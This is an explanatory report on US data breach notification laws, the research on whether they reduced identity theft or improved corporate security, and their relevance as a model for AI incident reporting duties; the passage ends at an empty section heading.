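# Data breach and cyber incident notification laws as a precedent for AI incident reporting

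## What is a notification law, and how could it produce evidence for policy?

A notification law requires an organisation to tell outsiders when intruders get into its computers or its data leak. The oldest American form is the breach notification law, which requires a company to notify the people whose personal data it has exposed. California's dates from 2003, and by 2018 all fifty states had one. Later federal rules require reports to investors or a government agency instead. Lawmakers have since extended the approach to AI. California now requires developers of the most capable AI models to report certain serious failures, which its statute calls critical safety incidents, and New York and Illinois have adopted similar laws. Cyber notification laws are two decades older, so researchers have had time to test whether they work as their supporters hoped.

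### One breach, several audiences

In September 2026, a hacker advertised online data stolen from CenterPoint Energy, a Houston company that supplies electricity and gas to 7 million customers in Indiana, Minnesota, Ohio and Texas. The hacker claimed to hold 7.49 million customer records, according to *CenterPoint Energy confirms data breach following claims on hacking forum* (Markovic, 2026).

CenterPoint told investors first. On Monday 14 September it filed a Form 8-K, the notice listed companies use to announce significant news, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates the stock markets. *Electric and gas utility CenterPoint Energy warns of data breach* (Greig, 2026) reports that, according to the filing, hackers had taken personal information about some customers, energy supplies had continued, and the company expected no material effect on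 its finances. Under securities law, a fact is material if a reasonable investor would think it important. The SEC's disclosure rule covers only material cyber incidents, so CenterPoint may well have filed by choice.

A company that exposes the data of 250 or more Texans must report the breach to the state's attorney general within 30 days of determining that it occurred, according to the Texas Attorney General's *Texas Data Breach Act*, an official summary of the law. The attorney general publishes a list of these reports. An entry added in October showed that a breach at CenterPoint had affected 1,062,060 Texans and exposed data including Social Security and driver's licence details, according to Afram News' *CenterPoint Data Breach Exposes Personal Information of More Than 1 Million Texans*. CenterPoint had not yet written to those people when it filed its report. Texas gives companies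 60 days to do so, so a customer could have read about the breach in the state's database before receiving a letter.

CenterPoint did not have to report the breach to CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. In 2022 Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which orders CISA to write a rule requiring critical infrastructure operators to report attacks. The rule would probably cover energy utilities, but CISA has not finished it. CenterPoint did inform law enforcement and "certain regulatory authorities", according to its filing, as quoted in Fox 26 Houston's *CenterPoint Energy confirms data breach of customer personal information* (2026).

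The theft left several partial records, and the only public total came from the hacker. The SEC filing gives a date, a vague "portion" of customers and a reassurance about money. The Texas list gives the number of people affected and the kinds of data taken, but for only one of the four states.

The duties behind these records arrived over more than twenty years:

- 2003: California's breach notification law, the first in the country
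- 2009: a federal breach notification duty for health records
- 2018: the last of the fifty states adopts a breach notification law
- March 2022: Congress passes CIRCIA
- July 2023: the SEC adopts its cyber disclosure rule
- 2025 and 2026: California, then New York and Illinois, pass reporting laws for AI developers

### The five parts of a reporting duty

Each of these laws must specify the same five things: what event triggers the duty to report, how serious the event must be, how soon the report is due, who receives it, and who else may read it. The table compares the Texas duty to report to the attorney general with the federal duty to report breaches of health records to the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). The terms of the federal duty come from HHS's *Change Healthcare Cybersecurity Incident Frequently Asked Questions* (2025).

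| Part | Texas | Federal health rule |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The company determines that a breach occurred | The organisation discovers a breach |
| Threshold | 250 or more Texans | 500 or more people; smaller breaches go into a yearly report |
| Reporting clock | At most 30 days | At most 60 days |
| Recipient | Attorney general, with separate notice to victims | HHS, with separate notice to victims and sometimes the media |
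| Confidentiality | Public list | Public list, after HHS has checked the report |

A company can discover an intrusion weeks before it determines what the intruder took, so a deadline triggered by determination gives it more time than one triggered by discovery. Even the date of discovery can be open to interpretation. After a ransomware attack in 2024 on Change Healthcare, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth that processes medical claims, thousands of hospitals and clinics may have had to notify their own patients. HHS decided that their 60-day deadline would start only once Change had sent them the information they needed.

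The threshold for notification can be a number of people affected or a judgement about harm. *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (Kesari, 2023), a study of all fifty states, contrasts laws that require notice once an organisation knows of a breach with laws that excuse notice unless harm is reasonably likely. The second kind sets a risk-of-harm threshold and leaves the judgement to the organisation that has the most to lose from an announcement.

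Reporting deadlines vary widely. Vermont allows 14 days to notify the attorney general and 45 to notify consumers, according to Kesari. Georgia requires notice without unreasonable delay but sets no fixed deadline, as the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Chick-fil-A data breach exposes personal information from loyalty accounts* (2026) pointed out, and doesn't require notice to any state agency. A shorter deadline gets a warning out sooner but gives investigators less time to find out what happened.

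The possible responses to a breach depend on who is notified. Customers can check their bank statements for fraud. A credit reporting agency, which Minnesota companies must notify within two days, can offer to freeze a customer's credit file so that nobody can open a new account in their name. An attorney general can investigate and sue.

Texas publishes its list of reported breaches, whereas Alabama lets a company mark information in its report as confidential, which exempts it from the state's public records law. Incident reports, which are accounts of an attack or failure filed with a government body, usually stay private. The argument for secrecy is that companies will write more frankly if customers and plaintiffs' lawyers can't read their reports. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking what officials do with the reports.

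### What such a duty might achieve

Kesari finds that breach notification laws have two purposes, to let consumers limit the damage and to push organisations to secure their data before a breach. People who look to these laws as a model for AI tend to care instead about whether the reports give officials and researchers facts on which to base later rules.

A notification law helps victims protect themselves only if the letter arrives in time, they read it, and there is something useful they can do. Sorting out a stolen identity takes about six months on average and between one and two hundred hours of work, according to figures Kesari cites. But the theft often surfaces months or years after the breach, when the victim has long forgotten the letter, and a credit freeze does not prevent a false claim on someone's medical insurance.

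Notification laws put pressure on organisations by making them fear exposure. A company that knows it will have to disclose a breach expects lawsuits, lost customers and an investigation by the attorney general, so it spends money on security to avoid them. The threat is credible, since Uber paid $148 million in 2018 to settle a multistate investigation of one breach. But the same fear also gives companies a reason to hide breaches. Kesari observes that without a law, organisations have a strong incentive to keep a breach private. A law makes concealment riskier but does not remove that incentive, and some companies may still look less hard for intruders or judge harm unlikely whenever the reporting threshold lets them.

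Reports are useful to a rule-writer if they are reasonably complete, can be compared with one another, and are read together. First reports can fall far short of this. In July 2024, while it was still counting, Change Healthcare told HHS that its breach had affected 500 people, the lowest figure that puts a breach on the department's public list. It later raised the estimate to 100 million, then 190 million, and by 31 July 2025 to 192.7 million, according to Nixon Peabody's *Change Healthcare Cybersecurity Breach Impact on Healthcare Providers* (2025). A researcher who copied the list in September 2024 would have put the breach among the smallest there. HHS lets organisations amend their reports, but the researcher would have had to check the list again to find the corrected figure.

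A law can do well on one of these counts and badly on another. A letter that tells customers to freeze their credit may prevent thefts, but a regulator may learn nothing from it if it omits how the hacker got in. An agency may learn a great deal from a detailed confidential report that does nothing to inform the victims. Each effect therefore needs its own test. Identity theft is the natural measure for self-protection, and the number of breaches or what organisations spend to prevent them is the natural measure for security. Statistics are less useful for judging whether a law produced evidence for policy, which requires checking documents to see whether the officials who wrote a later rule relied on the reports.

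People working on AI policy are interested in notification laws because of this last possibility. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes an "evidence dilemma": AI changes so quickly that early rules may entrench ineffective policies, while delay may leave society open to serious harm. It presents California's AI law, SB 53, as a way to ease the dilemma, because the law requires developers to disclose evidence that can inform later policy. Some people would start with incident reports and add binding rules when the reports show they are needed. A reporting duty designed this way is an evidence-generating disclosure, and it could be justified even if it changed no developer's behavior.

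### How researchers estimate what a law did

Kesari argues that notification laws should be judged by whether there is less identity theft than there would have been without them. Critics often point instead to the breaches that keep happening although every state has such a law. Researchers can't observe what would have happened without the laws, so they have to estimate it. They usually use the identity theft report rate, which is the number of identity theft complaints per capita made to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency. The FTC received about 1.43 million such complaints in 2021.

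The simplest method is difference-in-differences, which compares the change in places that adopted a law with the change over the same period in places that did not. Suppose complaints per 100,000 people rise from 100 to 110 in a state that adopts a law, and from 100 to 118 in states without one. The calculation is

(110 − 100) − (118 − 100) = 10 − 18 = −8.

Identity theft complaints rose in the adopting state, but the estimate is still that the law reduced them by 8 per 100,000, because the method assumes they would have risen by 18 without the law, as they did elsewhere. Different starting points don't by themselves bias the estimate. If the adopting state had gone from 120 to 130, it would have ended 12 above the others, and the estimate would still be −8.

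Synthetic control compares the adopting state with a weighted average of non-adopting states instead of a plain average. The researcher chooses the weights so that the average tracks the adopting state as closely as possible in the years before the law. If the two diverge afterwards, the gap is the estimated effect. Alberto Abadie and colleagues used the method in 2010 to study a Californian tobacco programme. Kesari uses a later version that handles laws adopted by states in different years, as breach notification laws were.

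Both methods rely on a guess about what would have happened without the law, and the guess can be wrong. If complaints in the adopting state would have risen by only 8 without the law, then a rise of 10 means the law increased complaints by 2, and the estimate of −8 has the wrong sign. This could easily happen when a legislature acts after an unusually bad year, since a spike tends to subside with or without a law. Synthetic control reduces this risk somewhat, because a weighted average of other states that matched the adopting state for the previous decade is a more believable comparison than a national average. But it cannot match a state that had the highest complaint rate in the country, because a weighted average cannot exceed its largest member.

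Whether a law looks helpful or harmful can also depend on the unit of measurement. Suppose complaints per 100,000 rise from 200 to 220 in the adopting state and from 100 to 118 in the others. The adopting state's increase is larger by 2 complaints per 100,000, so the law looks harmful. In percentages, complaints rose by 10% in the adopting state and 18% in the others, so the law looks helpful.

People in a state with a weak notification law, or in earlier years with none, can also benefit from other states' laws. When attackers broke into customers' loyalty accounts at Chick-fil-A, a Georgia restaurant chain, in June 2026, the Georgia press worked from a letter that the company had sent to the attorney general of Massachusetts. This narrows the gap that both methods measure and makes the laws look less effective than they are.

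Counts of FTC complaints are biased in the same direction. Breach victims are commonly advised to report any suspected theft to the FTC, as Afram News advised its readers after the CenterPoint breach. A law that leads to more notices may therefore produce more complaints from the same number of thefts, and no choice of comparison states will correct for this.

Finally, every state has had a breach notification law since 2018, so a study of later years can only compare states whose laws differ in their details. Simple versions of difference-in-differences are unreliable for earlier years too, because states adopted their laws at different times and these methods use early adopters as a benchmark for late ones. If the effect of an early law is still growing, the late adopter appears to do worse by comparison, and the difference is wrongly attributed to its own law.

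## What do state breach notification laws require, and have they reduced identity theft?

### From one state to fifty

In April 2002 intruders broke into a state data centre in Sacramento and accessed the personal information of California's state employees. The legislature passed the country's first breach notification law the same year, and it took effect in July 2003. Joe Simitian, who co-introduced the bill in the state assembly, later described its passage as largely accidental. The causes he listed included a spelling error, a news story on page three and "another bill altogether", according to *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* by Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti.

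California's law protected the state's residents even when the business holding their data was elsewhere, so a shop in Oregon that lost a Californian's data had to notify that person. In 2005 the law forced ChoicePoint, a data broker based near Atlanta, to tell Californians that criminals had obtained their records, and the company eventually counted about 163,000 victims across the country. Other states then passed similar laws to protect their own residents. *More Than a Suspect* (Bisogni and Asghari, 2020) counts ten states that adopted laws in 2005 and sixteen in 2006. Georgia, ChoicePoint's home state, passed a law that covered data brokers but not ordinary businesses.

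By the end of 2009 only five states had no breach notification law. Mississippi's took effect in 2011 and Kentucky's in 2014. The last three states were New Mexico in 2017 and Alabama and South Dakota in 2018, according to Hamilton (2025), a law review article on biometric data. Romanosky and his co-authors attribute the fast early spread of these laws partly to state legislatures copying one another. A bill that other states have already passed looks safe, and a legislator who opposes it has to explain why residents should have less protection than people in neighbouring states.

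Congress considered general federal breach notification laws in 2011 and 2014 but passed neither, so the states kept revising their own. Bisogni and Asghari found that 33 of the 50 states had amended their laws at least once by the end of 2018, on average about six years after adoption.

### How the laws differ

State breach notification laws require a covered entity to notify residents without undue delay when an unauthorised person obtains their name together with a sensitive identifier, such as a Social Security or driving licence number. States have added identifiers over time. According to Hamilton, thirteen states counted biometric data such as fingerprints by 2018, but only five had done so in their original laws.

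Beyond the core, the laws differ on several points that turn out to matter in the research.

The first law required a company to notify only the people affected. According to Kesari's timeline of the statutes, New York added a duty to notify state officials in December 2005, and 33 states required notice to the attorney general or a similar regulator by the start of 2023. A few of these states publish the notices. Many states also require companies to notify the credit reporting agencies, usually only of larger breaches. Arizona's threshold, for example, is 1,000 people.

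Most states set a risk-of-harm threshold, which excuses companies from giving notice of low-risk breaches. New Jersey requires companies that rely on it to put their conclusion in writing and keep the document for five years. Consumer advocates object that nobody outside the company sees how it judged the risk. According to Kesari's timeline, seven states have no such exemption: California, Georgia, Illinois, Minnesota, New York, Tennessee and Texas.

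Most laws also exempt encrypted data from notice, because a thief who cannot decrypt it has gained nothing. But many early laws did not address cases where the thief also took the encryption key, and some companies seem to have concluded that they did not have to notify anyone. Texas in 2009, California in 2017 and Colorado in 2018 began requiring notice when the key is stolen too, and about 22 states had done so by 2023. California legislators also intended the exemption to get companies to start encrypting their data properly.

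Penalties vary widely. When Romanosky and his co-authors surveyed the laws, Arizona and Arkansas capped civil fines at $10,000 and Florida at $500,000. Attorneys general can sue in nearly every state, but only about ten states expressly let victims sue under the breach law. In these suits, courts want proof of financial loss and usually dismiss claims for anxiety about future theft. California's privacy statute sets damages of at least $100 per record, so victims don't have to prove a loss.

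California and Oklahoma recently amended their breach notification laws, with effect from January 2026. For more than twenty years, California had required notice in "the most expedient time possible" without setting a number of days. SB 446 set a limit of 30 days, with exceptions for police investigations and for the time needed to establish what happened. Oklahoma added a requirement that companies report a breach to the attorney general if it affects 500 or more residents. Research has linked both fixed deadlines and reporting to attorneys general to fewer complaints of identity theft.

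### Have the laws worked on average?

Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2008) made the first attempt to measure the laws' effect on identity theft in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, an early conference draft of their study. They used the Freedom of Information Act to obtain the FTC's monthly complaint totals for each state from 2002 to 2006, and grouped them into half-years. They then ran a fixed-effects regression, the many-state version of difference-in-differences, which removes whatever is constant about each state and whatever happened to all states at once. They also adjusted for population, income, unemployment, credit freeze laws and the number of other fraud complaints, and attributed the remaining difference between states with and without a law to the law.

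The study found no significant effect. It estimated a fall of 0.03 complaints per 100,000 people, compared with an average of about 30 per half-year. The standard error was 0.63, so the study could rule out a large effect but not a fall or rise of up to about 4%.

A later manuscript of "Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?" reported that the laws reduced identity theft by 5.7%. The version published in 2011 put the reduction at 6.1%, the figure that later researchers cite.

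The main change was the amount of data. The draft's data ended in 2006, when 28 jurisdictions had adopted laws, most of them within the previous two years. A law was in force in only 14% of observations. The later version's data ran to 2009, by which time 45 states had adopted laws and a law was in force in 38% of observations. With more adopters and more time after adoption, the regression could detect a smaller effect.

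The later version also measures the outcome differently, using the logarithm of complaints in its preferred estimate so that the regression compares percentage changes. This matters because complaint rates vary widely between states. In 2006 Arizona had 149 complaints per 100,000 people and Vermont had 28.5. With the plain rate, the estimated fall was about 4% and only marginally significant. The change of scale can't explain the whole reversal, though, because the 2008 draft also tried logarithms and found a similar lack of effect.

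Romanosky and colleagues also tested whether states had adopted laws in response to years of unusually high identity theft. States with more identity theft did not adopt laws sooner or pass bills faster. The time from a bill's filing to its taking effect ranged from less than three months to two and a half years, and depended more on legislative calendars than on crime. When the researchers dropped each state and each of the later years from the analysis in turn, no single one accounted for the result.

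However, the paper compared late adopters with a group that still included early adopters. If the effect of the early laws fades, and there are signs that it does, this comparison makes the later laws look more effective than they were. The fall in identity theft was clearest about a year after adoption, at 3%, and was not statistically significant in the following period. The paper suggests that people took more care for a while and then stopped paying attention to the notification letters.

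Bisogni and Asghari studied data from 2005 to 2017. They rejected difference-in-differences because states were not on parallel trends before adopting the laws. Instead, they used a Bayesian multilevel model, which gives each state its own baseline but pulls the baselines towards one another, on the assumption that states differ but have something in common. They estimated that adopting a law reduced identity theft by 2.5%, give or take 3 points, a range that includes zero.

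They offer two reasons why their estimate is less than half the earlier one. The first is that large companies may have adopted a single national procedure for notifying people once the first states required notification, so a law passed in 2009 would have added little. By 2008, states with laws contained 84% of American firms. The second is that breaches account for only part of identity theft. Thieves also steal wallets and post, and some victims know the thief. Bisogni and Asghari cite a survey by the research firm Javelin in which 11% of cases came from data breaches. If that is right, a 2.5% fall in all identity theft means the laws prevented nearly a quarter of the theft that breaches cause.

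This calculation also helps in judging the other estimates, but the 11% is shaky. More than half of victims in one survey for the FTC did not know how the thief got their data, and an earlier Javelin survey attributed about 30% of cases with a known cause to businesses. At 30%, the 6.1% reduction would mean that the laws prevented about a fifth of breach-related theft. At 11%, it would mean they prevented more than half, and it is hard to believe that notification letters could do that.

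Many people who receive a breach notification letter do nothing. Romanosky asked readers whether they had checked their credit history, closed an account or done nothing, in a post for a general audience that the blogger Dissent (2010) republished in *Recommended*. In a 2007 survey for the FTC, 44% of identity theft victims had ignored a breach notification letter. Fewer than 10% of the people ChoicePoint notified accepted its offer of free credit monitoring. They may have been right to think the risk was small, but if so the letters were unlikely to prevent much theft.

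The economists Thomas Lenard and Paul Rubin had predicted a small effect in 2005. They argued in *An Economic Analysis of Notification Requirements for Data Security Breaches* that only about 2% of people whose data leaks become victims of fraud, and that even a well-designed notification programme would eliminate just 10 to 20% of the expected cost. If breaches cause between 11% and 30% of identity theft, that would mean a reduction of roughly 1 to 6% in identity theft overall. The measured average reductions, from 2.5% to 6.1%, fall roughly within that range. The early sceptics and the later researchers disagree less about the size of the effect than about whether it justifies the expense. Romanosky and colleagues valued a 5.7% reduction at about $87 million a year (range $25 million to $150 million), but did not estimate what companies and consumers spent on notices.

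### Do some provisions work better than others?

An average across fifty different laws may hide that some work well and others don't. Sullivan and Maniff (2016) examined the provisions separately in *Data Breach Notification Laws*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City study. They ran a regression on identity theft complaints up to 2015 and found five provisions associated with less identity theft and three associated with more.

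Kesari applied synthetic control to the same question. He first used it in a 2022 article on medical identity theft, which studied California's 2016 rule that notices must follow a set format, with clear headings for what happened and what the reader can do. His 2023 article covers all fifty states and two decades of complaints, and compares the states that adopted each provision with a weighted combination of states that lacked it. He left out states with fewer than five years of data before the change, which excluded California's original law.

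The table gives Kesari's estimates and the direction of the effect that, by his account, Sullivan and Maniff found for the same provisions. The state counts come from his timeline.

| Provision | States by 2023 | Complaints per 100,000 (Kesari) | Percentage change (Kesari) | Sullivan and Maniff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any breach notification law | 50 | −4.50 | −5.55% | Not compared |
| Notice to a state regulator | 33 | −10.67 | −9.58% | Fewer complaints |
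| Notice to credit reporting agencies | 34 | −10.43 | −7.71% | Fewer complaints |
| Notice when encrypted data and its key are stolen | 22 | −15.65 | −11.46% | More complaints |
| Fixed deadline | 19 | −7.88 | −9.32% | More complaints |
| Right of victims to sue | About 10 | −3.66 | −3.40% | Fewer complaints |
| No exemption for low-risk breaches | 7 | +5.15 | +4.91% | Fewer complaints |

Kesari reports about 10% fewer complaints under laws that require companies to tell a regulator or that cover encrypted data, and about 3 to 5% fewer under laws that require basic notice or allow private lawsuits. Laws that require notice even for low-risk breaches are associated with about 5% more complaints. He concludes that notice works best when it reaches someone with more time and expertise than the average consumer. For example, a credit agency can watch for suspicious applications, and an attorney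 general may reach residents more effectively than a company's letter.

The regulator result is the most convincing of these, since both studies agree on it and the mechanism makes sense, but the 10% estimate is less certain than it appears. In the analysis for that provision, Arizona shows a fall of more than 100 complaints per 100,000, about ten times the average. Arizona's requirement to notify its attorney general began only in August 2018, so its estimate rests on very few years of data. Arizona also used to have the highest complaint rate in the country, which makes it hard for synthetic control to match. When Kesari removed the outlying states, the reduction was 8.4%. When he removed all the states that the method had matched poorly, it was 6%.

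He also assigned the provision to randomly chosen states at random dates, 500 times, to see how large an effect the method would find where none existed. His actual estimate was near the edge of these results, which suggests that it is more than noise.

A more serious problem is that some states adopted several provisions at once. Florida introduced notice to the regulator, notice to credit agencies and a fixed deadline on the same day in July 2014. Vermont introduced two of these on one day in 2012. Kesari estimated the effect of each provision without adjusting for the others, so the change in Florida's complaints after 2014 contributes to three rows of the table. Readers therefore can't add the rows together. If the six reductions were independent, a state with all six provisions would have cut identity theft complaints by nearly 40%, a larger share than breaches appear to cause.

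The encryption estimate has the same limit even when taken alone. Few breaches can involve both encrypted data and its key, so notices of such breaches could hardly reduce all identity theft by 11%. Most of the fall would have to come from companies encrypting data they had previously left readable. California's legislators hoped for this, and Kesari thinks it is the most likely explanation. But he had no data on how many companies changed their practice, and Sullivan and Maniff found that encryption rules were associated with more complaints.

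Kesari attributes the disagreements to his longer data series, which extends to 2020, and to his method. Linear regression on provisions measures correlations, which can reflect the kind of state that adopts a provision rather than the provision's effect. That criticism is fair, but it doesn't settle which answer is right about deadlines or low-risk breaches, because synthetic control has its own trouble with bundled provisions and short histories. The working paper by Brad Greenwood and Paul Vaaler, which is mainly about the number of breaches, adds to the doubt. According to Kesari, it found that states' first laws had no effect on complaint rates.

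Bisogni and Asghari found that publishing breach notices online, as some state attorneys general do, had no clear further effect on identity theft. They see this as good news because it suggests that companies notify their customers whether or not the notice will become public.

### Do complaints measure theft?

All these studies count complaints, so they miss victims who don't notice the theft, don't know they can report it to the FTC or an agency that passes complaints on to it, or don't bother to. In 2005 the FTC recorded about 248,000 complaints, while a survey it commissioned implied 8.3 million victims, so about 3% of victims complained.

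Because so few victims complain, a small change in how many do can look like a rise in identity theft. If breach letters raised the share of victims who complain from 3% to 3.15%, complaints would increase by 5% even with no additional theft.

People who complain to the FTC are also not typical of identity theft victims. According to Romanosky and colleagues, about 45% of victims in a government survey had an existing credit card misused, but only 11 to 12% of FTC complaints involved this kind of theft. Banks usually refund such charges, so victims have little reason to report them. Complaints therefore overrepresent serious cases, and a notification letter that prompted more people to report minor ones would raise the total sharply.

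Breach notification letters may prompt more people to file identity theft complaints, but this is uncertain. In the 2008 draft, complaints rose by a statistically significant 1.2 per 100,000, or about 4%, in the first six months after a law took effect. New letters could cause such a rise by prompting complaints before they had time to prevent any theft. But the rise disappeared when data through 2009 were added.

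They tested for this problem, which they called "awareness bias". To measure public exposure to the subject, they counted mentions of "identity theft" in two newspapers per state in every half-year. The result held after they adjusted for this coverage. They also pointed out that FTC complaints had followed the same trend as several independent surveys. Neither argument fully answers the objection. Newspaper coverage can show how much people in a state read about identity theft, but not how many of them received a breach letter from their bank. The match between complaints and surveys supports the overall national trend, but it is little evidence of whether complaints jumped in particular states when their laws took effect.

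This matters most for the one unfavorable result in Kesari's study, the 5% increase in complaints where companies must report even low-risk breaches. These laws produce the most letters, including letters about the least dangerous breaches. If letters prompt complaints, these laws should raise complaints even if theft stays the same or perhaps falls. Kesari acknowledges this possibility, but replies that there is no strong evidence that letters increase complaints, either in other research or in his own estimate for first-time laws. Those laws created the largest jump in letters, and complaints fell by 5.55%.

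The reply has some force, but a first law might both prompt complaints and prevent theft, with prevention having the larger effect. Letters about serious breaches let people protect themselves, for example by freezing their credit, while letters about harmless breaches raise awareness but prevent almost no theft. So the effect on complaints could be too small to see when breaches are serious and still dominate when they are harmless.

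Kesari prefers a different explanation. If a company can avoid an embarrassing announcement by showing that a breach was harmless, it has a reason to investigate properly and to store data in a way that makes breaches harmless. Removing the exemption removes that reason. Others have argued that people who get too many warnings learn to ignore them all, which would also increase theft. Both explanations are plausible, but the study doesn't test either.

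A simpler reason for caution is that the 5% figure comes from only six states, excluding California, which had too little earlier data. Five of the six adopted the stricter rule as part of their first breach law, between July 2005 and January 2006. Kesari had about five years of complaints from before those laws, the minimum he allows. The estimate therefore compares five or six states with the rest of the country after 2005, and it also reflects anything else that affected complaints in Texas, New York or Georgia in those years. Sullivan and Maniff, with data to 2015, found the opposite, that an exemption is associated with more complaints. On this evidence, a legislator has no good reason to think that an exemption either increases or reduces identity theft.

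Breach notices may prompt more victims to file complaints, but this could only make the average reductions of 2.5 to 6% look smaller than they were. The result for laws that require reporting to a regulator is also less affected than most, because a report to the attorney general does not by itself send consumers more notices. That result is weaker because it depends on how states were matched, and because other provisions adopted with the reporting requirement could explain some of the effect.

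Counting complaints also misses any benefit to people who still become victims. A Javelin survey cited by Romanosky and colleagues found that losses were 21% lower when the victim discovered the theft within a week. A customer who reads the letter, checks the account and catches the theft early has benefited from the law, but would still be counted as a complaint.

Researchers would need better records to produce better evidence. They can't see the FTC's individual complaint files, which are open to law enforcement agencies and might show who had received a breach notice. Instead, they use annual totals for each state or whatever they can obtain under the Freedom of Information Act. In 2007 the legal scholar Chris Hoofnagle proposed requiring banks to publish how much identity theft they see, which would provide figures that don't depend on whether victims complain. In 2023 Kesari wrote that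 researchers still had very little data of this kind.

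## Have breach notification laws made organisations more secure?

Breach notification laws can reduce identity theft without making companies more secure, because customers who receive a warning can freeze their credit. Researchers have tested most of the steps by which the laws were supposed to improve companies' security.

### Why disclosure might deter breaches

The deterrence argument is that managers invest in security beforehand because they expect that announcing a breach would drive away customers, damage the firm's reputation and bring lawsuits. California's legislators meant disclosure to shame firms with poor security, according to Murciano-Goroff (2019), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Increase Firms’ Investment*. Vaaler and Greenwood (2023), in *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, also describe a slower effect, in which consumers learn which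 companies protect data well and companies can then compete on security as they do on price.

A hypothetical example shows how the incentive works. Suppose a company has a 4% chance of a breach each year, and a breach that became public would cost it $5 million. Without a law, one breach in four becomes public, so the expected loss is 4% × 25% × $5 million = $50,000 a year. With a law, three in four become public and the expected loss is $150,000 a year. A security upgrade that halves the risk saves $25,000 a year without the law and $75,000 with it. If the upgrade costs $50,000 a year, the company buys it only under the law.

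The law changes the decision in this example only because announcing a breach is expensive. If an announcement cost $500,000 instead of $5 million, the upgrade would save just $7,500 a year even with the law, and the company would not buy it. The law's effect therefore depends heavily on how much customers and courts punish a company for a breach it has announced.

### Do customers leave?

In September 2014 the journalist Brian Krebs revealed that hackers had been stealing card details from Home Depot, the largest American home improvement chain. They had installed malware on the tills and taken 56 million card numbers over several months, and the company seems not to have noticed until Krebs's report. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (Hydari, Liang and Telang, 2024) used the breach to test whether shoppers punish a breached company.

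The researchers obtained the debit card payments that one large bank had processed at 302 Home Depot stores in five states, covering nine weeks before the news and eleven weeks from the week it broke. They compared the 188 stores that had a Lowe's, Home Depot's main rival, within three miles with the 114 that did not. All the Home Depot stores belonged to the breached company, so none could serve as an unaffected comparison, and neither could Lowe's, because it would gain any customers Home Depot lost. The researchers assumed that customers of the 114 stores would mostly keep coming, so if shoppers punish breached companies, sales should have fallen further at the 188.

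They did not. The estimated difference in the logarithm of weekly sales was 0.00. Other cut-off distances between one and six miles gave estimates between −0.04 and 0.04.

This is weaker evidence than it sounds, partly because the method detects only the extra loss at stores with a rival nearby. If the news had cut sales by 5% at every store, because some people put off a new kitchen or drove four miles to a Lowe's, the estimate would still be zero.

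The estimate is also imprecise. Its standard error is 0.09, so the 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of effects that the data can't rule out) runs from a fall of 16% to a rise of 19%. That range includes a 10% fall in sales, even at the stores with a Lowe's nearby. Home Depot's stores sold about $80 billion of goods that year, so a 10% fall at all of them for eleven weeks would have cost the company about $1.7 billion in sales. The estimate for customer visits is more precise. Its standard error is 0.03, so the data rule out a relative fall of more than about 5%.

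Other evidence suggests that customers react mildly. Hydari and colleagues cite work by Ramkumar Janakiraman and others on a retailer that sold through several channels, only one of which hackers had breached. Customers of that channel spent less there, but they moved to the retailer's other channels, and the fall in spending faded with time. Hydari and colleagues offer a sensible explanation for this mild reaction. News of one breach barely changes shoppers' estimates of the chance that the same shop will be breached again, and shoppers know nothing about security at other shops.

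### Are lawsuits a bigger threat?

A victim's chance of suing successfully depends partly on which federal appeals court covers the case. Vaaler and Greenwood compare these courts' decisions. In 2012 the court that covers Boston rejected plaintiffs who could point only to a threat of future harm. In 2017 the court for Washington, DC let a case proceed because the hackers had plausibly taken Social Security and credit card numbers. A plaintiff whose case proceeds must still show that this particular breach caused the loss. *Breached and Denied* (Pang and Vance, 2025) describes a class action over a 2018 breach at the hotel company Marriott, which affected more than 130 million people. Marriott argued that the case should not go ahead because nobody could demonstrate economic harm to those people.

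Large breaches can still be very expensive. Estimates of what the retailer Target paid for its 2013 breach range from $248 million to $2.2 billion. But a substantial share went to banks and card networks, and Vaaler and Greenwood think that state notification laws probably made little difference to how soon those businesses found out. The deterrent effect of a notification law depends on the cost it adds by making a breach public, and Target would have owed much of this money without such a law.

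Companies do seem to respond when they reliably bear the cost of a security failure. Hydari and colleagues give an example from the security engineer Ross Anderson, who compared British and American banks in the early 1990s. American law made banks pay for card transactions that customers disputed, whereas British banks could insist that their systems were infallible and blame the customer. The American banks spent less on security than the British ones and got better results. Victims of data breaches have no similar rule making companies pay for their losses.

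### Do managers see the cost coming?

Home Depot's statements suggest it did not expect customers to leave. In a press release of 18 September 2014, it warned investors about liabilities, litigation and the cost of repairs, but did not mention lost sales.

Home Depot had also had a recent warning, as the malware on its tills was a variant of the program that hackers had used against Target the year before. Hydari and colleagues take this as a sign that Target's disclosure had not spurred Home Depot to improve its security. That may be too harsh, since Home Depot had less than a year to protect the tills in nearly 2,000 stores, though it probably had more reason than most companies to foresee a breach.

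Managers who foresee the cost of announcing a breach can also respond in ways that don't improve security. In *State Breach Notification Laws Aren't Working… But They Could*, a 2023 talk based on his research with Greenwood, Vaaler suggested that some firms accept the risk and buy insurance. Some executives seem to have protected their own money. Hilary, in *Data Breach Disclosure Laws and Insider Trading*, reports that after states adopted notification laws, company insiders sold shares faster and at a larger profit, and the companies' public disclosures became more ambiguous.

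The best evidence that the laws changed managers' thinking comes from an interview study published in 2007 by a law clinic at the University of California, Berkeley. The clinic studied how security chiefs in various industries made investment decisions, asking about internal organisation, market pressures and responses to the new laws (TRUST, *CSO Perspective on Security Breach Notification Laws*, 2007, an announcement from a co-funder). The study concluded that the duty to notify publicly led organisations to adopt stronger security standards, whether or not consumers paid attention to the notices (quoted in Schneier on Security, *Security-Breach Notification Laws*).

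The clinic held only seven in-depth interviews, and security chiefs benefit from a law that strengthens their case for a bigger budget. It also could not compare the interviewees' companies with similar ones that no law covered. Still, the interviews suggest an effect that sales figures would miss, because executives may dread announcing a breach more than the commercial effects justify, and a security chief can use that dread in a budget meeting. Executives may also fear for their jobs, since Vaaler notes that Target's chief executive lost his after the company's breach.

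### Did companies invest more?

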